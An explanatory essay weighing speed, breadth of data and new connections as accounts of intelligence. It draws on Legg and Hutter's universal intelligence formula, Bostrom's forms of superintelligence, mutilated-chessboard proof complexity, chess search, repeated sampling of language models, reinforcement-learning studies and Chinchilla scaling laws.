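# Is intelligence mainly speed and data, or the making of new connections?

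## Speed, data and new connections: three accounts of intelligence

Intelligence ordinarily means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems, but there is little agreement beyond that. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions for a 2007 study. People who argue about how far artificial intelligence (AI) can go often have different definitions in mind. Three ideas of intelligence recur in these arguments: computing fast, having learned from a great deal of material, and seeing connections nobody had seen before.

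If intelligence is speed, a pocket calculator ought to count as bright, because it multiplies two ten-digit numbers before a person could copy them down. An encyclopedia ought to count too if intelligence is data, since it contains more facts than any of its readers will ever know. Charles Darwin computed slowly and knew less than an encyclopedia, but in 1838 he read Thomas Malthus's essay on human population and saw that the same struggle for food could shape species. Almost everyone would call Darwin the intelligent one of the three. This supports the view that intelligence is making new connections, but only weakly, because Darwin had also spent five years on the *Beagle* gathering specimens, and nobody knows how many worse ideas he went through first.

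Which of these ideas is right affects how soon an AI could improve. Companies can buy more and faster chips more readily than they can find new data or new ideas, so an AI whose intelligence was mostly speed could improve sooner than one that had to wait for either. It also affects whether intelligence requires a drive to act (a tendency to pursue outcomes without a request for each step). A calculator or a library plainly has no such drive, but a mind that looks for new connections might need one. However, the orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

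### What each account claims

On the speed account, a mind is more intelligent the more computation it does in a given time. The idea is old. Francis Galton's early mental tests measured reaction times and the ability to tell sounds apart, while Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, preferred more complex tasks such as counting coins and defining words (Legg and Hutter, *Universal Intelligence*, 2007).

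"Fast" can refer to two different quantities, though. Speed here means how many steps one chain of thought or computation completes per second. Throughput is the total work done per second by all the chains running in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with a baker, who can get better by baking a cake faster or by baking more cakes. One oven that bakes a cake in six minutes and ten ovens that each take an hour have the same throughput of ten cakes an hour, but only the fast oven can serve a customer who wants a cake in six minutes.

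Throughput can replace speed when a job splits into independent parts, but not when each step needs the result of the one before. The guide's example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

The data account holds that intelligence depends mainly on how much material a mind or a machine has learned from, and how varied that material is. The psychologist V. A. C. Henmon came close to this view in 1921 when he defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They answer that knowledge counts only so far as its owner can use it, which seems right. A defender of the data account should therefore focus on what a system has learned from rather than the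 information it stores.

On the connection account, the mark of intelligence is finding a useful relation between ideas that nobody had related before. J. Drever's 1952 definition leans this way, since it makes the degree of intelligence depend on how complex or abstract a relationship a person can grasp. Usefulness matters because pairing ideas at random is easy and almost all such pairs are worthless, so anything that makes connections well also needs some way to tell the good ones from the rest.

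Psychologists who study test scores treat speed, knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory classifies human mental abilities using more than a century of statistical work on tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a version with sixteen broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (working out novel problems), comprehension-knowledge and three kinds of speed: cognitive processing speed, decision speed and psychomotor speed. Making new connections is not listed as a separate ability, and the closest to it is fluid reasoning.

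### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

A similar division appears in writing on superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, which leaves open how it would be smarter. His 2014 book distinguished three forms, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is good at tasks that can be divided into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot.

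The first two forms correspond closely to speed and throughput. Making new connections fits best under quality, but quality is much broader. It would also include an entirely new faculty, comparable to the human ability to make sense of a visual scene, even if that faculty never linked two ideas. The sources also differ on whether quality requires a minimum speed. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, requires such a system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind, whereas the reading-group guide has no such condition. A machine that spent a century on one theorem beyond any mathematician would qualify only under the guide's wording.

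The guide does not treat breadth of data as a separate form of intelligence. Data comes in through the collective form, because the members of a group usually know different things. The guide concedes that this diversity lets a group do more productive thinking than one person could, but does not consider this unique to collectives, because a single fast system could also take varied approaches, one after another. That reply works less well for knowledge than for approaches, since running faster does not give a system information it has never had the chance to learn.

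*Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, from the same reading group, questions whether quality differs from speed at all. A person with enough patience can carry out by hand the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so can in principle compute anything a computer can. A quality superintelligence would then be a radically faster human. The argument is valid as far as it goes, but it proves too little to support the speed account, because the person needs the program first, and finding the right one may be the whole difficulty. "Speed" also stops explaining anything if it covers every case in which a human would need longer than the age of the universe.

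Bostrom thinks the differences between the three forms matter less in the long run. They have different "direct reach", meaning that each is especially good at different tasks, but the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. This is plausible, but it leaves open how long the building would take, which is most of what a forecaster wants to know. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the biggest problem with the book's argument is that it offers too little on the nature of intelligence.

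### Legg and Hutter's definition

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without specifying how it works. They looked for what ten existing definitions, most of them by psychologists, had in common, and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition mathematically.

An agent, in their set-up, is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds. The two take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward (a number for how well things are going), the agent sends back an action, and so on. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that learns will notice after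 some rounds and change its guess. The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

and the symbols mean the following.

- π (pi) is the agent: a rule that takes the history of the interaction so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
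- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Every extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1,024 times less.
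- Σ adds up the weighted results, and Υ (upsilon) is the sum, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weighting builds in Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although Legg and Hutter give a longer polynomial that fits the four numbers equally well and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns does well in simple environments, which count most toward its score. The score also depends on doing well across many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very well in one rather complex environment but gets almost no reward elsewhere, so its score is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after which observation would score higher.

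No program can compute K in general, so one can only approximate a real system's score on this measure. K also depends somewhat on the reference computer used to measure program length, so switching computers can change how agents rank. Legg and Hutter admit both weaknesses and present the formula as a definition, not as a practical test.

The formula contains no term for how the agent, π, works internally, so three quite different agents could score highly. One is a gigantic look-up table of ready-made answers, which the philosopher Ned Block imagined as an objection to tests of behaviour. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent gets its results, and that the table would count as intelligent if it did well across enough environments. Another is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which weighs every computable environment against its experience, works through every possible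 future and picks the action with the best prospects. It has the highest possible score, but no machine could ever run it. The third is an agent with modest resources that spots the hidden regularity in each environment. The table takes the data account to its limit, AIXI shows what unlimited computation would achieve, and the third agent relies on something like making connections. People who hold any of the three accounts can therefore accept the definition and still disagree.

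Legg and Hutter's formula, however, gives no credit for speed itself. Because agent and environment take turns, it counts moves rather than seconds, so an agent that ponders for a thousand years before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves at once. An agent does score higher if it can learn from few observations, which Legg and Hutter call being "data efficient". The inventor Ray Kurzweil included the optimal use of limited resources, including time, in his definition. Legg and Hutter object that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That is hard to dispute as a point about what the word "intelligence" means, but speed matters to anyone who wants to know what an AI system will have achieved by next year. François Chollet's later definition instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

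The formula also assumes an agent that pursues reward. Legg and Hutter allow that something with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they argue that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence.

### What a language model is

Most of the evidence on AI systems concerns language models. A language model is a program that takes a text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has produced a sentence, a proof or a piece of software.

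Training sets the model's parameters, typically billions of adjustable numbers that its calculations depend on. The first stage uses the broadest data. The training software goes through an enormous collection of text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces attempts at a task, an evaluator scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The evaluator might be a proof checker, a set of tests for a computer program, or a second model trained on people's ratings. This is the loop in Legg and Hutter's definition, with the evaluator's score as the reward.

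Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer. Developers can use it in two ways. The model can generate a long chain of intermediate tokens before it answers. Each token depends on the ones before it, so generation speed determines how long the user waits. Alternatively, many copies of the model can make separate attempts at once, with an evaluator to choose among them, in which case throughput is more important. Neither method gives the model new training data.

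### Three readings of "mainly"

The claim that intelligence is mainly speed, mainly data, or mainly the making of connections can mean three different things. It can be about what people mean when they call a mind intelligent, why one existing mind outperforms another, or which ingredient a given system would benefit most from having more of now. People easily confuse the three, and an argument for one can sound like an argument for the others.

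The scores of two OpenAI models in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) show how much the answers can differ. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth up to 10 points, and gives GPT-4 (2023) 27 points out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) 57. Four of the ten abilities are relevant here.

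| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Points GPT-5 still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On the first reading, intelligence is not mainly any of these, because the definition gives all ten abilities the same weight. On the second, it is mainly reasoning, which supplied 7 of the 30 points that separate the two models, more than any other ability. Knowledge supplied 1 point and speed none. On the third, speed ranks above knowledge and reasoning, because GPT-5 had more left to gain in speed (7 points) than in either of them. Its largest shortfall was in storing new memories, which is not the main ability in any of the three accounts.

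These figures support few further conclusions. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the equal weights rather than deriving them from evidence, and a missing point of speed may not matter as much in practice as a missing point of reasoning. Their speed tests cover simple tasks such as reading, copying and reacting to a stimulus. Their reasoning tests include deduction, planning and guessing what other people believe, so a high score does not prove that a model makes new connections. The table also does not show what produced the seven points. More varied training text, more reinforcement learning or more test-time compute could each have done so.

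## Speed: what faster computation can and cannot buy

The view that intelligence is mainly speed rests on three premises that are largely true but do not establish it, even together. First, computation keeps getting cheaper, and AI methods that use a great deal of it have usually beaten methods built on human understanding. Second, a mind that ran thousands of times faster than a human one would finish a career's work in days. Third, an ordinary person with enough paper could carry out any computation that a better mind performs, which suggests that the better mind is only faster.

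### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use ever more computation eventually outperform other methods by a wide margin. Computation doesn't get much cheaper during a typical research project, so researchers improve their programs by building in what they know about the subject. This helps at first, but it makes the programs harder to scale. Over a longer period, computation becomes vastly cheaper and a simpler method overtakes them.

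The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, but its programs also relied on learning to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Neural networks outperformed hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes in images.

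This record is strong evidence against building human knowledge into AI systems by hand, but weaker evidence for the speed account. Sutton names two methods that scale with computation, search and learning, and learning needs data. A Go program can produce its own games, but a speech recogniser needs recordings of people talking. Somebody also had to invent self-play before more computation could improve a Go program through it. Sutton does not object to such inventions, since he wants researchers to build methods of discovery into their systems instead of the discoveries themselves. In his examples, programs can also check results quickly, because a game has a winner and a transcript can be compared with the correct one. The lesson may apply less well to questions whose answers take years to check.

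### A human mind run faster

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. In a passage Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom says that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is roughly right, since eight hours times a million is about 900 years of nonstop work.

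This example is the strongest argument for speed, because only the mind's speed has changed and the result would be extraordinary. But the outside world would not speed up. To an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, a week-long laboratory experiment would seem to last about 190 years. The example also assumes that the person being emulated could already write a thesis at normal speed.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had already asked what happens without that assumption. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that thinks very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for something more. He argued that speed alone could matter, since a prisoner whose captors thought a million times more slowly would have years to devise advice that incidentally led to release. But he doubted that a dog's mind running at very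 high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life. He added that the result might differ if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

Nobody can run this experiment, so it appeals to intuition, but there is a good reason behind the intuition. Running a process faster produces the same results sooner. If a dog would never arrive at Pythagoras's theorem however long it lived, a dog that thought faster would not either. Speed therefore helps a mind only with problems that it would solve given more time, and a defender of the speed account needs to show that all problems are of this kind.

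### The universality argument

The universality argument from the previous section is supposed to show this. Bostrom (1997) gave an early version in *Genius dogs*, a post to an online discussion group. He argued that a person with scrap paper and an appropriate program could do whatever a superintelligence does if she worked fast enough. This assumes that a Turing machine can compute whatever a brain does, which the physicist Roger Penrose disputes. Bostrom then extended the argument to dogs, partly as a joke. In his example, a trainer teaches twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and a push of the paw as output. A very powerful computer then runs emulations of their brains. The instructions are on a virtual tape, so the dogs don't need to remember them. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the output at each step is whatever most of the dogs chose.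 Together the dogs form a machine that runs a general intelligence algorithm or simulates the brain of a human genius.

If each of the twenty poodles erred on 5% of steps, independently of the others, the vote would fail to produce a correct majority only about once in 90 million steps. But the poodles would run a program for adding up grocery bills just as reliably. Adding more of them would make the computation more reliable but not more intelligent, because the intelligence is all in the program on the tape.

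Two replies appeared the same day. Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, held that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. He suggested testing this by giving such a person unlimited time on hard problems from Mensa, the high-IQ society. Yudkowsky (1997), under the same title, answered that a sped-up brain is a superintelligence if intelligence means exaflops (billions of billions of arithmetic operations per second), but not if it means what he called "smartness".

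Finney and Bostrom can both be right, because the person still has to get the program from somewhere. The person could search for it by testing every possible program in order of length. This would eventually work, given a way to recognise success and to handle programs that never stop, but the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit. A program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, is one of about 10^301 possibilities, and a searcher a million times faster could reach programs only 20 bits longer in the same time. The universality argument therefore reduces quality to speed only at speeds that no computer could ever have.

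### What a million-fold speed-up buys

How much speed helps depends on how quickly the work grows with problem size. Suppose a computer can solve problems up to size *n* in the time available, and somebody replaces it with one a million times faster.

| Steps needed for size *n* | Largest problem the faster computer can solve |
|---|---|
| *n* | 1,000,000 times as large |
| *n*² | 1,000 times as large |
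| *n*³ | 100 times as large |
| 2^*n* | about 20 units larger |
| 35^*n* | about 4 units larger |

A better method can move a problem from one row to another. For example, finding duplicates in a list of a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. Sorting the list first, which puts duplicates next to each other, takes about 20 million steps, or 25,000 times fewer. For a billion names, sorting takes more than ten million times fewer steps. The speedup from sorting grows with the length of the list, whereas a faster chip gives the same speedup at every length.

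Sorting gets the answer sooner because it leaves the chip fewer steps to complete. One could call this a kind of speed, though the chip completes no more steps per second than before. Somebody found this shortcut by noticing that order makes duplicates easy to find.

### The mutilated chessboard

A domino puzzle illustrates the difference better. An 8-by-8 chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the board?

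One way to find out whether dominoes can cover the board is to try placing them. The square to the right of the missing top-left corner must share a domino with either the square on its right or the square below it. The solver picks one, moves to the next uncovered square, and goes back to change the most recent choice whenever a square has no free neighbour left. Every sequence of choices fails. Someone working by hand would learn very little from this, because the failure of the first thousand arrangements does not show that the next one will fail.

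The other way is to look at the colours. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, and no arrangement can work. This argument takes a few seconds to check and applies equally to a board with a million squares on each side. It is a clear case of insight, since the colours play no part in the question and the solution is short once someone considers them.

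A computer can get through all the cases on the 8-by-8 board quickly, so speed is a good substitute for insight at that size, but not on larger boards. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1964) conjectured in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* that the problem would be very difficult for programs that search for proofs, because the usual counting argument does not translate easily into the logical language they used.

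Dantchev and Riis, in *"Planar" tautologies, hard for Resolution*, proved his conjecture for resolution, a proof method with essentially one rule. Resolution works on clauses, which are statements that at least one of several things is true. From "A or B" and "not A or C" it derives "B or C". To show that a tiling is impossible, one writes down clauses which require exactly one domino on every square, and then derives further clauses until a contradiction appears. The theorem is that any resolution proof for a board with 2*n* squares on each side has size

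2^Ω(*n*)

where Ω(*n*) means at least some fixed positive multiple of *n* once *n* is large. The guaranteed minimum length thus doubles every time the board grows by a certain fixed number of rows. Michael Alekhnovich independently proved a weaker bound, with the square root of *n* in the exponent, in a paper that appeared in 2004.

Dantchev and Riis treat a resolution proof as a strategy in a game. An Adversary claims to have a tiling, and a Prover tries to show that the claim is false by asking whether particular dominoes are in place. The Prover may forget earlier answers. She follows a list that gives a move for every set of answers she might remember, and a short resolution proof would provide a short list.

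The region of the board that could still contain the contradiction starts as the whole board and ends as nothing. The Adversary can answer so that no single question shrinks this region by more than a constant factor, so at some point the region must cover a sizeable part of the board but not nearly all of it. The border of such a region has a length proportional to *n*, and the Prover has to remember answers all along it. Any particular set of that many answers has only an exponentially small chance, in *n*, of matching the Adversary's choices, because the Adversary decided at random beforehand how to fill small zones of the board. A list that always wins therefore needs exponentially many positions.

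Practical programs face the same limit. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a set of clauses can all be true together. In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) report that the solver Kissat needs a proof of more than 65 million clauses for a board only 20 squares wide. They then write the proofs differently, using a count that moves across the board one column at a time.

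Within a column, a vertical domino covers one square of each colour, so horizontal dominoes have to carry any imbalance into the next column. The count gives each horizontal domino a weight of 1 or 2, depending on the colour of its left-hand square, and keeps only the remainder when the total is divided by 3. The missing corner makes the remainder 2 after the first column, and every complete column leaves it unchanged. The last column, which also lacks a corner, would need a remainder of 1, a contradiction.

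With this count, the board can be 140 squares wide before the proof reaches a million clauses. Bryant and colleagues raise that width to 384 by proving a repeated step once and reusing it. On a large enough board, their proof is shorter than the clauses that state the problem. Computation still matters, because checking proofs that reuse steps becomes impractical beyond a width of about 420, where one stage takes more than 30,000 seconds. But a resolution solver made a million times faster would gain only a fixed number of rows, whatever width it had reached before.

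The count depends on variables that do not occur in the original clauses, such as "the remainder after column 5 is 2". Plain resolution cannot introduce such variables, although the proof system that Bryant and colleagues use can. Even there, the idea for the count came from people. Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019), in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, remark that the abstraction behind the colour argument is hard for automated reasoning to discover. They found another short argument that is much easier for a program to compute. Whether a problem needs insight or only search therefore also depends on which ideas the search can express.

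Bryant and colleagues also give a rough measure of how much computing speed one idea can replace. They asked a solver to prove that *n* colours are too few for an *n*-by-*n* board on which no two squares a queen's move apart may share a colour. If *n* colours were enough, every row would have to use each of them exactly once, but solvers have difficulty deriving this. For a 9-by-9 board, the solver took 801 seconds without that fact and 0.26 seconds with it, the same speedup as a computer about 3,000 times faster would give. For an 8-by-8 board, the speedup was about 570-fold. For a 10-by-10 board, the solver took 12.5 seconds with the fact and did not finish within an hour without it.

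### Why speed buys little depth in chess

Chess has no known counterpart to the colour argument, so programs have to search. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves. Looking one ply ahead (one move by one player) means examining 35 positions, two plies means 35² or 1,225, and *d* plies means about 35^*d*. If a computer becomes *s* times faster, the extra depth it can reach in the same time is

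log *s* / log 35

For a million-fold speed-up this is 6 / 1.54, or about 3.9 plies. That is roughly two moves by each player.

Programs can do better by skipping positions that cannot affect the choice of move. Once a program finds one White reply that refutes a Black move, it can skip White's other replies. If the best move is always tried first, this method, called alpha-beta pruning, reduces the number of positions to about its square root. The effective number of moves per position drops from 35 to about 5.9, and the same speed-up adds about 7.8 plies to the search depth. To come near this ideal, a program needs good judgement about which move to try first.

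Searching eight plies deeper is a large advantage over an otherwise equal opponent, so chess programs get much stronger with faster hardware. But each additional ply multiplies the work by about the same factor. Without pruning, looking ten plies deeper would take about 2.8 million billion times as much work.

### Positions per second and playing strength

Chess programs also show how much judgement can substitute for search. The hundreds of specialised chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, together examined roughly 100 to 200 million positions per second, according to *Deep Blue* (2002), a paper by its designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu. In 2018, David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published a comparison in *Science* of two much stronger programs. Stockfish, a conventional engine whose evaluation function programmers had refined over years, searched about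 60 million positions per second. AlphaZero, which had learned entirely by playing against itself, searched about 60,000. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero examined a thousand times fewer positions than Stockfish and still won the match. Its neural network did far more arithmetic on each position than Stockfish's evaluation did, so it did not use a thousand times less computation overall. AlphaZero also did much of its computing before the match, when it used thousands of specialised chips to generate training games and learned to judge which moves were promising. In 2020, Stockfish's developers adopted a small neural network, which made each position slower to evaluate but made the program stronger.

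In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games, using Stockfish's evaluations of the available moves as the correct answers. When it plays, the network rates each legal move and picks the best, without examining the moves that might follow. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, a level typical of grandmasters, although it did considerably worse against other programs. The network can play strong chess without searching during a game, but it still depends on search done beforehand, because Stockfish searched to produce the evaluations that the network learned to approximate.

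In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured how much computation during play can be replaced by computation during training. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained many AlphaZero-style programs with different amounts of compute and let them search for different lengths of time during play. At a given playing strength, ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much compute during play. A program with a hundred times the training compute would need only about 1/225 as much compute per move to play equally well, as long as there was still that much search to cut. He also found that a program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games.

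These results fit the speed account in one respect, because playing strength rises at a steady rate with more computation. However, that rate holds for one family of methods on small boards. Jones's programs also all had AlphaZero's method from the start, so the results don't show how much computation it would take to invent it.

### Many attempts by a language model

A cruder way to turn computation into results is to run a language model on the same question hundreds of separate times and keep an answer that passes a test.

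If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 250 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, the chance over 250 attempts falls to about 2.5%, and if it is zero, the problem stays unsolved. Researchers call the average of this probability over a set of problems pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts.

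*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the models of the time gained from repeated attempts at the same problem. One test set consisted of real software bugs, with automatic tests to check each proposed fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each bug, it fixed 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best system of the day in a single attempt. Over a wide range, each tenfold increase in attempts raised the share of problems solved by roughly the same amount.

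On the mathematics problems in the same study, Llama 3 models given 10,000 attempts produced at least one correct answer to more than 95% of the problems, but no automatic test could pick it out. Results from majority voting, or from having a second model score the answers, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. Majority voting would work for Bostrom's poodles because each dog is usually right, but it fails on hard problems, where the right answer may be one of the rarest. The value of throughput depends heavily on the evaluator, since more attempts can add correct answers that these methods cannot distinguish from wrong ones.

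### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Developers now train models with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers, and the models become much better at solving such problems in one attempt. The training might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might make the model reliably solve problems it previously solved only occasionally. In the second case, training reduces the need for repeated sampling, much as Jones's extra training reduced the need for search, but does not enable the model to solve new problems.

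Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities or makes them more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. They gave models many attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, both before and after the training. The trained models did better when each had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made existing solutions more likely and had narrowed the range of what the models tried.

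A trained model can solve more problems than the original when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets many. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 0.9 problems on average, compared with 0.11 for the original. With 500 attempts at each, the original almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A.

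Some of the original model's successes could be lucky guesses, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning in most cases. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, still thought guessing was a serious problem. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, using another language model to judge the reasoning. By that measure, the trained model outperformed the original on mathematics competitions even with many attempts. This result depends on the judging model's accuracy, but the objection is fair, particularly where answers are short whole numbers.

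Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, objected that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and it then solved some kinds of problem that the original model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. Training did little to extend what the model could solve on mathematics problems that it already handled well. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, reached a conclusion closer to that of Yue and colleagues. They found that training sometimes enabled a model to find new solutions, but that the model usually lost more old solutions than it gained.

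Short training on familiar problems probably mainly sharpens what a model already does, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can add something new. None of these studies tested the largest commercial models, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning, so they cannot show how much such training can add. Yue and colleagues did find that training a model on solutions written by a stronger model, which gives it new material instead of more attempts, clearly expanded the range of problems it could solve.

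Pass@*k* also becomes a poor measure of ability when *k* is very large. A language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would produce almost any proof. If a solution is 200 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, one success takes about 10^60 attempts. Saying that such a model "already had" the ability repeats the mistake in the universality argument, which holds that a person with scrap paper can already do everything a superintelligence can. It is more reasonable to say this of a model that needs only a few hundred attempts and a reliable test, because a company can buy that much computation today.

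## Breadth of data: whether knowing more is being smarter

Yue and colleagues found gains from training on a stronger model's solutions, which gives the data account of intelligence some support. Some AI researchers have acted on this idea by writing knowledge down by hand, and others by having programs learn from text that people had written for other purposes.

### From Cyc to language models

The computer scientist Doug Lenat thought computers lacked intelligence mostly because they lacked common knowledge, so he began the Cyc project in 1984. He and Edward Feigenbaum called this idea the knowledge principle, which holds that a program performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use. The economist Robin Hanson holds a related view, that intelligence consists of a great many small pieces.

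Cyc's staff wrote statements in a formal logical language. Many were too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. A program called an inference engine then combines the statements to derive their consequences. If Ana attended a meeting in London on Tuesday morning, it can deduce that she was not in Tokyo at the time.

Lenat and Marcus (2023) defend this approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. A user can inspect every step of Cyc's reasoning and trace each piece of knowledge to its origin, whereas a language model's output is plausible but not always correct. They recommend combining the two. But after almost four decades of work and millions of statements, Cyc had not become a general intelligence, and language models had overtaken it on most tasks people care about.

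Cyc's history counts against writing knowledge by hand more than against the data account of intelligence. People can write only so many rules, and much of what they know, such as how a polite refusal sounds, is hard to put into rules. A language model learns both kinds of knowledge from examples. Its developers can also measure how much it improves with each additional batch of text.

### The scaling law

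The best-known measurement comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.
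- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E, which they estimated at 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A / N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. They estimated A at 406.4 and α at 0.34.
- B / D^β is the extra loss from having limited data. They estimated B at 410.7 and β at 0.28.

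Doubling the data cuts the last term by about 18%, because 2^(−0.28) is about 0.82. Halving the term takes about twelve times as much data.

The effect on the total loss is much smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling the text would lower this to about 1.91. The loss keeps falling as data grows, but each equal improvement requires several times as much text as the last, and developers may not be able to find that much.

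### Corrections to the fit

The five constants are estimates, and later work has changed them. The fitting program starts from a grid of possible values, adjusts each set to reduce the error, and keeps the best result. The ranges listed in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) for the original procedure give 4,500 starting points. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the result and found that the original program had stopped too early and that the published values were rounded too heavily. The reported uncertainty was also implausibly small, since that precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

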